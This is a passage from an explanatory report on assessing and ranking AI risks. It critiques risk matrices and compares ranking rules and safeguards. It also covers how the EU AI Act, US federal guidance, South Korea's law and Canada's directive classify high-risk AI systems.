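Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled computers around the world, an outage that Bloomfield and Rushby list among recent system failures. The evidence for AI is much thinner. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how hospitals that adopt similar diagnostic models could all disadvantage the same group of patients, but they don't measure this effect. They call the lack of methods for modelling correlated failures across AI systems a crucial gap in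 current research. Until such methods exist, an assessor can calculate both extremes, as with the 100 hospitals, and plan for the worse one if it would overwhelm the emergency services.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics object that numbers based on guesses look more reliable than they are. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings about AI agents. *Towards provable probabilistic safety* calls traditional quantitative risk assessment unusable where its estimates may be far from the real risk.

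Wisakanto and colleagues reply that they offer orders of magnitude, not exact figures, and that a documented estimate is a better basis for decisions than an intuition or a statement that something is "plausible". A company that releases a product has already judged its risk acceptable, whether or not it has written down a number. Writing the number down lets other people correct it. A security engineer, for example, can object that the filter misses far more than 3 documents in 10.

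This reply is a convincing argument for writing estimates down, but wide bands don't remove the false precision. Suppose each of the three steps in the document example could be about three times more or less likely than the assessors think. If all three errors are in the same direction, the true likelihood could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. That range covers three bands, but the assessors would have reported only one. Written numbers are also open to risk hacking, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade the results.

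*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a more honest format, which gives a range of probabilities and separately states how strong the knowledge behind it is. A careful assessment may still have to report weak knowledge. In the document example, a company that would block outside documents even at a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 can act on the range alone. If it would block them only above 1 in 100, it can't decide from the range and should first test the filter and the assistant.

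## Ranking contexts by severity and likelihood

Estimates of severity and likelihood don't set priorities by themselves. Someone has to combine them, and different ways of combining them can put different contexts first. Suppose a government safety office oversees four AI systems and has these estimates, all invented:

| Context | Dangerous failures a year | Average deaths per failure | Expected deaths a year |
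|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that assesses symptoms | 10,000,000 uses × 1/1,000,000 = 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tool that calculates drug doses | 100,000 uses × 1/100,000 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delivery drones | 1,000,000 flights × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Power-grid controller | 1/10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The last column shows expected deaths, the yearly average over a very long period, calculated by multiplying the previous two columns. Many organisations don't have figures like these, or don't trust them, so they use a coarser tool called a risk matrix.

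### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. Some versions number the levels and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Suppose the safety office uses these levels, and puts any value on a boundary into the higher level:

| Level | Failures a year | Average deaths per failure |
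|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 5 | 1 or more | 10 or more |

The drones score 4 × 4 = 16, the chatbot and the dosing tool each score 5 × 3 = 15, and the grid controller scores 1 × 5 = 5. The drones rank first, although the office expects them to kill only a tenth as many people as the chatbot. The grid controller ranks far below the drones, even though its expected death toll is the same.

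Part of the error comes from range compression, which puts very different risks in the same level. The top likelihood level includes both the dosing tool's one failure a year and the chatbot's ten, and the top severity level includes both 10 deaths and 1,000. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10 percent.

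Multiplying the levels adds another error because, like FMEA scores, they are only ranks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, calls such numbers ordinal, meaning that level 4 is worse than level 2 but not twice as bad. In the office's matrix, most levels are ten times the one below, so the numbers behave like logarithms and it would make more sense to add them. If the office also created higher levels, so that ten failures a year and 1,000 deaths each had their own, the chatbot would score 6 + 3 = 9 and the other three contexts would score 8. That would correctly put the chatbot first, though the levels would still be too wide to separate the dosing tool from the drones.

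AI developers do similar arithmetic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that scores hazards from 1 to 64 with the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The formula adds duration to speed of onset, but these are different quantities, so their sum has no clear meaning. It also leaves out the number of people harmed. The company scored zero in the evaluation for how precisely it defined its method, because it was unclear how the company arrived at the score for each component.

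A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order even when no scores are multiplied. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, but the small spill would be rated medium and the large one high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

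Cox proved that reversals can be systematic when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and every hazard follows the rule

frequency = 0.75 − severity.

If a hazard's likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, a two-by-two matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. It rates a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5, which means both are above 0.25 and their product, the risk, is more than 0.125. It rates a hazard "medium" if one value is 0.5 or more, which means the other is at most 0.25 and the risk is at most 0.125. Every medium hazard is therefore less risky than every low one. The matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

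The negative correlation behind this result is common, because safety work tends to make the worst hazards rare. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for reversals in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Range compression was severe, with a thousandfold difference between the smallest and largest risks in the "low" category. But they found no reversal among the real infections, and found one only after adding four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

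That is mildly reassuring, but the test was lenient. The researchers assigned the severity ratings themselves and used them both to place the infections in the matrix and to calculate the "true" risks, so an inaccurate severity rating could not have shown up as a disagreement between the two.

### The case for keeping the matrix

The main argument for matrices is practical. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says they draw senior managers' attention to the main risks without overwhelming them with detail. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend them to AI companies, partly because a company can put catastrophic, financial and reputational risks in the same table.

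Ranked levels also suit harms that have no common unit, such as violations of rights. *AI Harmonics* (2025) makes the same argument for comparing psychological, financial and physical harms. This argument supports using ranks to describe severity, but not multiplying them.

Krisper would replace risk matrices with numerical ranges or probability distributions, which a computer can combine while keeping the uncertainty visible. Krisper concedes that numerical methods can also leave out an important factor, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an assessment was right. Vatanpour and colleagues would use matrices to start discussions but not to make decisions. Cox notes that there has been little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

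Better design can help people compare risks on a matrix. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested how well members of the British public could compare flood risks. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix did no better than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, with 1,273 participants, each level was five times the one before, and the researchers labelled the levels either 1 to 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. People with the larger labels answered an average of 10.39 of 18 comparison questions correctly, compared with 7.61 for people with the 1 to 5 labels. Even the group with the larger labels got about four in ten wrong, although professional risk managers might do better.

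It seems reasonable to use a matrix to sort a long list of contexts quickly and pick out some for closer study. But the cells are too coarse to decide which of two contexts should get a given sum of money, as Cox also points out, because a category doesn't show how much a safeguard would reduce the risk or what it would cost.

### Three ways to rank with numbers

The simplest numerical rule is to rank contexts by expected harm. Gasiola and colleagues define it as

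expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E),

where P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, s(E) is its severity, and the sum covers every harmful event the system could cause. The figures for expected deaths in the four contexts are a simple version of this, with one kind of event for each context.

A severity-first rule starts with the worst plausible harm and considers likelihood afterwards. Gasiola and colleagues describe a regulator that sets a severity threshold and obtains probability estimates only for systems above it. The order matters because a regulator that first discarded everything less likely than once in 1,000 years would drop the grid controller before assessing how many people it could kill.

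A third rule ranks safeguards by how much harm they prevent relative to their cost. Suppose the office can halve the risk in each context, at a yearly cost that differs between contexts. In the severity-first column below, the grid controller comes first because one failure could kill 1,000 people. The other contexts are ranked by expected deaths, because we assume a single failure in any of them would kill at most one person.

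| Context | Deaths averted a year | Yearly cost | Cost per death averted | Rank by expected harm | Rank by severity first | Rank by cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom chatbot | 0.5 | €1 million | €2 million | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dosing tool | 0.25 | €0.1 million | €0.4 million | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Delivery drones | 0.05 | €0.2 million | €4 million | Joint 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Grid controller | 0.05 | €0.5 million | €10 million | Joint 3 | 1 | 4 |

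Each rule puts a different context first, although all three use the same estimates.

### Choosing between the rules

When the budget is fixed and the numbers are reliable, it makes sense to rank contexts by cost per death averted. If the office has €0.5 million, it can protect the dosing tool and the drones for €0.3 million and avert 0.3 deaths a year. Spending the full €0.5 million on the grid controller would avert 0.05 deaths a year.

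Even then, unless it can buy safeguards in part, the office should compare combinations of safeguards rather than simply work down the list. If it had €1 million and started with the dosing tool, it couldn't then afford the chatbot's safeguard. Adding safeguards for the drones and the grid controller would bring the total to 0.35 deaths averted a year, whereas the chatbot's safeguard alone would avert 0.5. With another €0.1 million, the office could pay for both the chatbot's and the dosing tool's safeguards and avert 0.75.

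The case for severity-first is stronger when people can't recover from a failure or learn from it in time. The drones and the grid controller each have 0.1 expected deaths a year, so someone who counts every death equally might rank them the same. But suppose both are ten times as dangerous as the office thinks. The drones would kill about one person a year, and the office would probably notice within a few years and respond. The grid controller would still have about a 99 percent chance of running for a decade without a failure, so the office might not discover its mistake until a failure killed 1,000 people. A long blackout could also overwhelm hospitals and cause harm that the estimate leaves out.

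Poor probability estimates also favour the grid controller, though this doesn't require giving up expected harm. Suppose the office thinks its figure of 1 in 10,000 is equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. The average of the two possibilities is

(1/1,000 + 1/100,000)/2 ≈ 1/2,000,

which gives about 0.5 expected deaths a year, as many as for the dosing tool. The high possibility adds much more to the average than the low one takes away. An office that uses only its middle estimate will therefore tend to underrate the contexts it knows least about.

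When nobody can justify even a rough probability, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, meaning how weak the defences against the harm are. For the grid, engineers could check whether staff can disconnect the controller and run the network by hand. Koessler and Schuett also suggest giving severity more weight than likelihood in a matrix for catastrophic risks from AI.

Severity-first ranking can neglect common harms that kill one person at a time. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the office would never study the chatbot, even though it has the most expected deaths. The rule also depends on what counts as a single failure. One bad answer may kill one user, but a flawed update could give the same bad answer to thousands of people before anyone noticed. If that is plausible, the chatbot's worst case should be ranked much closer to the grid controller's.

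All three rules ignore who bears the risk. Suppose a million people use the chatbot equally often, so each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it in a year. If all the drones fly over one neighbourhood of 1,000 people, each resident's chance is

0.1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000,

a hundred times higher, although the total number of expected deaths is ten times lower. The residents may never order anything by drone, while the chatbot's users at least chose to ask it a question. Ranked by cost per death averted, the drones could stay near the bottom of the list for years. To prevent this, the office could first set a maximum risk for any one person and apply the ranking only to contexts that stay within it.

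A ranking by harm also leaves out a system's benefits. Gasiola and colleagues propose a "balancing analysis" that considers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and the costs of regulating. If the chatbot persuades five people a year to seek treatment that saves their lives, the office should still try to make it safer, but withdrawing it would lead to more deaths overall.

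### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a danger is not a good reason to delay acting against it. According to Gasiola and colleagues, it had a key role in EU law on environmental and health hazards, where it justified preventive measures when the science was uncertain. In a stricter form, it requires developers to show that a product is safe before anyone uses it.

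The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the strict form contradicts itself because regulation and delay carry risks too. For example, suppose that hospital staff working without the dosing tool would make errors that kill two patients a year. The tool is expected to cause 0.5 deaths a year, so holding it back until its maker had proved it safe would result in 1.5 more deaths a year.

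This is a strong objection to applying precaution everywhere, but it is weaker in the case of the grid controller. If engineers already run the network safely and the new controller would only save some money, a year's delay costs little and could prevent a disaster. The case for precaution therefore depends on whether the harm would be irreversible and whether the alternative is tolerable, and the office can check both.

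An office can also choose how precautionary to make its estimates. Gasiola and colleagues note that an assessor can use the upper end of a probability's plausible range to avoid missing a danger, or the lower end to avoid needless regulation. Using the upper end everywhere will push contexts with little data up the list. That may be acceptable if the office first collects data on them, but it would be wasteful if the office went straight to expensive safeguards.

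### From rank to safeguards

Once the office knows where to start, it has to decide what to do there. The options run roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating domain | Drones stay away from schools and crowded streets | Failures can still happen inside the limits |
| Fallback | A simple program takes over the grid when sensor readings look abnormal | Something has to detect the failure in time |
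| Human confirmation | A pharmacist approves unusually large doses | It takes time, and people may approve out of habit |
| Outside approval | Independent engineers test the grid controller before use | It delays the benefits, and the testers can miss the same dangers |
| Refusal to deploy | The grid operator keeps its existing controls | The existing method has risks too |

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching the form of human oversight to a system's level of risk. That level depends on how much a decision relies on the system's output and on the consequences of a wrong decision. For low-risk systems, such as one that schedules patients' appointments, people monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong. For medium-risk systems, such as one that predicts which students will struggle, a person reviews each recommendation before anyone acts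 on it. For the riskiest systems, such as one that recommends whether to approve a loan, a person makes the decision and the AI only advises.

The proposal is easy to apply, but nobody has tested it, and the results depend on who does the rating. Even Kandikatla and Radeljić put credit approval in the middle group in their general discussion but in the top group in their worked example. They also call for a human to confirm the action or take control when an automated car has to avoid a collision, but a person would often be unable to respond in time. If confirming takes two seconds, a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in that time.

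They acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies, and cite a warning that clinicians and patients may get the blame for an opaque system's failures. Higher risk therefore doesn't always call for more human involvement. In an emergency that lasts a second, an automatic fallback or a lower speed limit would help more than human review.

Volume also affects which safeguards are practical. The chatbot ranks first by expected harm, but if clinicians spent three minutes checking each of its ten million answers a year, the work would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 300 full-time staff. It would be much cheaper to narrow the chatbot's operating domain, for example by having it send anyone with chest pain straight to emergency services.

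The ranking changes after each safeguard. Once the office halves the chatbot's risk, the chatbot and the dosing tool have the same expected deaths, so the office could reasonably spend its next euro on either. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes safety engineering as a loop in which engineers assess the risks, add safeguards or change the product, and assess it again, even after release.

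Somebody must also decide when the remaining risk is low enough to stop reducing it. Gipiškis and colleagues call this arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it combines technical and moral judgement. In older industries, engineers can often look up an approved threshold in a standard, but new AI systems usually have no such threshold. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a developer's safety team or managers should not settle the moral part alone, and that the decision should reflect what society finds acceptable.

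### Risk hacking

Risk hacking can involve the choice of ranking rule as well as the choice between risk per use and risk per year. A lower rating usually means fewer obligations, so companies have a reason to favour whichever rule makes their own product look safe. The chatbot's maker could argue for severity-first ranking, because a single bad answer kills at most one person. The grid operator could argue for the office's matrix, where its controller scores only 5. Both companies could avoid attention this way even if their estimates were honest.

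The result also depends on how a company describes its hazards. Koessler and Schuett point out that splitting a risk into more detailed ones lowers the rating of each. In the office's matrix, the chatbot as a whole scores 15. If its maker assessed 20 groups of symptoms separately, and the failures were spread evenly, each group would have half a failure a year and score 4 × 3 = 12. With 200 groups, each would score 9, although the users would be in just as much danger.

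Small changes near a boundary can have a similar effect. The drones score 16 because the office expects 0.1 failures a year. If their operator persuaded the office to lower its estimate to 0.09, the likelihood level would fall from 4 to 3 and the score from 16 to 12. A 10 percent change in the estimate would therefore reduce the score by a quarter and move the drones from first place to third. An assessor who looked only at the final score would not see how little the estimate had changed.

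Gasiola and colleagues base their warning about risk hacking on companies' incentives and don't document a case of it. Deliberate manipulation would also be hard to tell from an honest disagreement about method, so limiting the opportunities for it is safer than trying to prove bad intent. The office could fix the scales, the level of detail and the ranking rule before any company submits its estimates. It could also ask for the results under several rules, as Gasiola and colleagues recommend for probability estimates, and have companies explain any large differences.

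Even if the office asks for several rankings, it still has to choose between them. If it prioritised every context that came first under at least one of the three numerical rules, it would prioritise three of its four contexts. Gasiola and colleagues call the choice of method political.

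## How laws select high-risk applications

Legislators who regulate AI have to tell companies in advance which systems the rules cover. The EU's AI Act does this with legal categories, so nobody has to estimate expected harm first. A system is high-risk if it meets the conditions of Article 6(1), which covers regulated products and their safety components. It is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if it has a use listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies.

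The European Commission published the most detailed guide to both routes, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on May 19, 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But national authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

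### Products and their safety components

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions for classifying an AI system as high-risk. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances and many other goods. The product must also require third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks before sale that it meets legal requirements. EU product laws generally reserve this check for complex or dangerous goods, so the AI Act builds on an existing ranking.

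An AI system is a safety component if its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, intends it to prevent or reduce danger. An example is a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone steps into its cell. A system is also a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

The European Commission illustrates the second way with AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Although its purpose is not safety, the software is a safety component if the appliance's design means a software fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. The rules for gas appliances require an independent check, so the software would be high-risk. Software that only schedules heating around a household's habits would not normally be high-risk, because a fault would only make the house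 uncomfortable or raise the bill.

In a footnote, the Commission accepts that a thermostat may qualify once foreseeable use by children or vulnerable people is taken into account. An unheated flat in January could kill a frail tenant, though it would only be a nuisance for most others.

The failure test amounts to a small hazard analysis. The Commission names the system's architecture and its "failure modes and effects" as the key evidence, so a provider would need something like the FMEA described earlier. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft sets no probability threshold, so two engineers could agree that the combustion software will fail dangerously once in ten million hours and still disagree about whether it is high-risk.

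In the Commission's reading, a product can meet the condition about independent checks even if no outsider examines it. Some product laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers check their own products if they have followed official technical standards that cover all the safety requirements. The Commission still considers an AI safety component in a toy checked this way to be high-risk.

### The listed uses

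Annex III covers eight areas, but most AI in those areas is not high-risk, because only the specific uses named in the list count. Most of the examples below come from the European Commission's draft.

| Area | Use in the high-risk category | Similar use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Comparing faces in camera footage with a police database | Checking a traveller's face against the photo in their own passport |
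| Critical infrastructure | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Predicting the load on a data network |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a school | Sorting applications by the grade applied for |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Finding discriminatory wording in a job advert |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | Detecting money laundering to meet an accounting firm's own legal duties |
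| Migration | Helping officials to assess visa applications | Scanning visa documents and filing them in fixed folders |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge to interpret the law | Removing names from court judgments |

Classification depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, not on the number of people affected or the system's error rate. A provider cannot avoid the category just by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from classification. A provider also cannot avoid it by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because they count as one system if their joint output influences a decision about someone. The same rule applies to AI agents that work together.

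For critical infrastructure, whether a system is listed as high-risk can depend on its operator's legal status. Under the draft, a power-grid controller is high-risk only if it has a direct safety role and a national government has formally identified its operator as critical. If a town's utility does not have that status, the same controller is not on the list, although a failure would be just as dangerous for the residents.

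The supplier may not know which case applies, because customers do not have to disclose their status. The Commission replies that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical operators can demand this in their contracts. Contracts may work for operators with strong legal resources, such as large utilities.

AI that detects worn parts can have a safety function, but the draft excludes maintenance-prediction tools for roads and gas pipelines when other safeguards work without them. This is reasonable if those safeguards are independent of the tools, but less so if engineers have stopped inspecting the pipes because the software usually finds the faults.

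### Four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | Example that would qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Detecting duplicate documents in a visa file | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
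| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing where completed benefit checks departed from earlier practice | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

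The reasoning behind the exemptions is that systems like these do not materially influence decisions and so are unlikely to do much harm. But the European Commission confirms that harm is not assessed separately. A system that meets a condition may be exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".

In one of the Commission's own examples, software that finds incomplete forms and starts their return to applicants could count as a narrow procedural task. If it handled 500,000 forms a year and wrongly returned 2 percent, it would delay 10,000 people, some of whom could miss a deadline, even though the software never judged anyone's case.

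Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must write down their reasons before the system goes on sale, register it in an EU database, and show the assessment to the authorities on request. Authorities can fine a provider they find has misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Changing the list

Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The first condition is what keeps companion chatbots out. For the second, the Act gives 11 criteria. They include:

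- how widely people use the system, and how autonomously it acts
- whether it has already caused harm
- how serious the harm could be, and how many people it could affect
- whether people can opt out, and whether they are in a vulnerable position
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- how large and how likely the benefits are.

These criteria cover most of what a careful risk assessment would consider, including reversibility. But the Act does not weight them or estimate the risk of any use already on the list. "At least as risky" could therefore mean as risky as the most dangerous listed use or only as risky as the least dangerous.

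The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so would not reduce the overall level of protection. It must review the list every year. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a change and can extend that period by another three.

### What follows from classification

High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for errors and bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it records events and people can oversee it. The provider must also test the system's accuracy and robustness, run a quality-management system, and monitor the AI system after sale. Organisations that use the system must follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Some of them, including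 public bodies, must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

For most of the listed uses, providers check their own compliance. Biometric systems are the only listed ones that may need an outside assessor.

The same basic duties apply to a high-risk system whether it ranks applicants for a summer job or monitors a weak bridge for overloaded lorries. Providers can do more in the riskier case, but the high-risk label does not show which system is more dangerous. An authority with ten inspectors and 1,000 high-risk systems would still have to rank them by danger.

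### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before the first of these dates, postponed the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. It also moved machinery to a separate regime.

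Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The standards matter because companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

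The Commission was also late with the guidelines, missing its February 2026 deadline. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Lawmakers also thought the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify. But, as before, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

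The law firm briefing Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the definition as narrowed, but the change seems modest. The Commission's draft, which quotes the old definition, already excludes convenience and efficiency from the safety functions. The gas-appliance software would still qualify because its failure could poison people.

The category may have become narrower where only property is at risk. The general definition still mentions property, but the new failure test for efficiency and convenience systems mentions only health and safety. Software that saves water in an unstaffed warehouse, but could flood it, might therefore fall outside the category, though a court would have to decide.

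Another change helps makers of connected devices. A product no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1) if it needs an independent check only because of an issue such as radio interference that poses no danger to health or safety.

One objection to the delay is that it can exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. In general, the rules apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specify that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2032 that was launched in November 2027, and the tool would still be outside the rules. Distribution shift makes this worse, because applicants by then may differ from the people in the training data.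 Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The EU's data protection authorities objected to another part of the Commission's original proposal, which would have ended the registration of exempted systems. They warned that this would encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to. Lawmakers kept registration but removed the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The database will show which condition a provider relies on but not its reasons, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

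The Commission does not appear to have published final guidelines as of early December 2026. It extended its consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The final version will have to take account of the new definition.

### The United States, South Korea and Canada

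In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for AI in US federal agencies. It does not cover private companies or national security systems. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had separate categories for rights and safety.

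The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as safety-critical functions of dams and power grids. An agency can decide that a particular use does not fit the definition, but it must document its reasons. For their high-impact systems, agencies had one year to apply minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal. After that, they were to stop using systems that did not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

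This approach combines a list with judgement, but which systems it covers depends heavily on how "principal basis" is interpreted. If a caseworker follows a fraud score in 95 percent of cases, the score in practice decides almost every case, yet the agency could still describe it as one factor among several. Records of how often staff overrule the score would be better evidence than the agency's description.

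South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, covers private companies as well. It lists areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and lending. A system in one of these areas is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. The government can add areas by decree, which should be easier than adding one to the EU's list.

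Companies in South Korea must review whether their own AI systems are high-impact, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm. This gives careful companies an official answer and shows the ministry where the law is unclear. Companies that would prefer not to know don't have to ask. The penalties are also light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

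Since 2019, Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. The questions cover topics such as the type of decision, the data and the possible effects on people. Each answer earns points, and the total as a share of the maximum determines the system's impact level.

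| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and difficult to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible |

The safeguards become stricter as the level rises. At levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision. A department can lower its score by reporting safeguards of its own. If it earns at least 80 percent of the points available for these, its risk score falls by 15 percent. A system that starts at 56 percent would then score

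56 × 0.85 = 47.6 percent,

which moves it from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. So a department that reports enough other safeguards can remove one of the most important.

The directive applies only to the federal government. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI in Canada's private sector lapsed in January 2025.

### Predictability and gaps

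A list should make the law easier to predict for the uses it clearly covers. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, can find that use in Annex III and plan for the rules. Borderline systems are much harder to classify. The draft guidelines on Annex III run to nearly 150 pages, and the classification often depends on a small design choice. In an example from Mayer Brown, software that writes job descriptions could be exempt if a human has specified the qualifications, but would be high-risk if it chose them itself.

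Canada's questionnaire is also predictable because its questions are public. A department can calculate its level while still designing the system and see which changes would lower it. This is useful if the changes make people safer, but changes that only improve the answers are the same risk hacking that affects other scores.

Scoring leaves fewer gaps because an unforeseen use still gets a score if it falls within the scheme's scope. But Canada's questionnaire covers only administrative decisions, so it would not normally apply to a power-grid controller. A questionnaire can also miss dangers that its questions don't cover.

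Adding up the answers can also hide a severe answer among several mild ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a questionnaire has ten questions, each worth up to 4 points, and uses Canada's thresholds. A system that could kill someone scores 4 for severity, 4 for irreversibility and 1 on each of the other eight questions. Its total is 16 out of 40, or 40 percent, which puts it in level II. A system that can do only moderate, correctable harm scores 2 on the first two questions and 3 on each of the rest. Its total is 28 out of 40, or 70 percent, which puts it in level III.

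A minimum level for irreversible harm would correct this while keeping the score. Legislators could also combine the score with a list, automatically including the uses they know to be dangerous and requiring a score for everything else. Most companies would get an early answer, and the score would still catch some uses the list left out. This would mean more paperwork for harmless systems, so the questionnaire would have to begin with a few questions that quickly screened them out.

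### Who classifies the system

In all four schemes, an organisation with an interest in the result makes the first classification. In the EU and South Korea this is mainly the company, and in the United States and Canada it is the agency or department that wants to use the system. This conflict of interest exists whether a scheme uses a list or a score. With a list, the organisation might misdescribe the system's purpose, and with a score, it might give inaccurate answers on the form.

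Outsiders can check Canada's scheme more easily than the EU's. Canadian departments must publish their completed assessments, so critics can challenge particular answers. The EU's shortened entries give critics less information. National authorities could partly make up for this by reclassifying a random sample of exempted systems each year and publishing how often they disagreed with the provider. Until the high-risk rules apply, nobody can measure how accurate the providers' classifications are.

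### Systems with no single purpose

General-purpose systems are the hardest to fit into a list of uses. Under the European Commission's draft, a chatbot counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot screening job applications.

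This gives providers a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in all their documents, but a small business can still paste 50 job applications into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The business could then have the provider's duties without the technical documentation, because the original provider does not have to hand it over if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

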